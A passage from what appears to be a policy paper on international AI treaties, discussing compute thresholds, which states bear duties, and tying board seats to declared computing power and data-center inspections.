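The lower a compute threshold is, the more countries have to act. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train its R1 model, according to Scher and colleagues. Belfield's notification rule would not cover a run of that size, but the IAIO's suggested threshold would. The US–China treaty would normally ban it. As training gets cheaper, a duty that now affects two countries could affect dozens without any change to the treaty.

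Duties that apply only to states with frontier AI are fairer in one respect, because the work falls to the countries where the risk arises. They also give those countries a reason to insist on designated seats, since most members of the assembly would be voting on rules they would never have to follow. Universal duties would instead give states without frontier AI grounds to complain, because they would have to police trade and register chips under standards that the board controlled.

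A treaty could reduce both problems by using the same figure to assign seats and duties. Any state whose declared computing power earned it a designated seat would also have to accept inspections of its largest data centers. None of the nine designs in the first table does this. The link would encourage more honest declarations, because a state that exaggerated its computing power to get a seat would have to let inspectors count its chips, and one that hid chips to avoid inspection could lose its vote on the board. A government that valued secrecy more than a seat could still hide chips, so the agency would need independent information on where chips had gone. If the treaty gave the United States and China seats by name, it would have to require their inspections separately, because neither could lose its seat by hiding chips.
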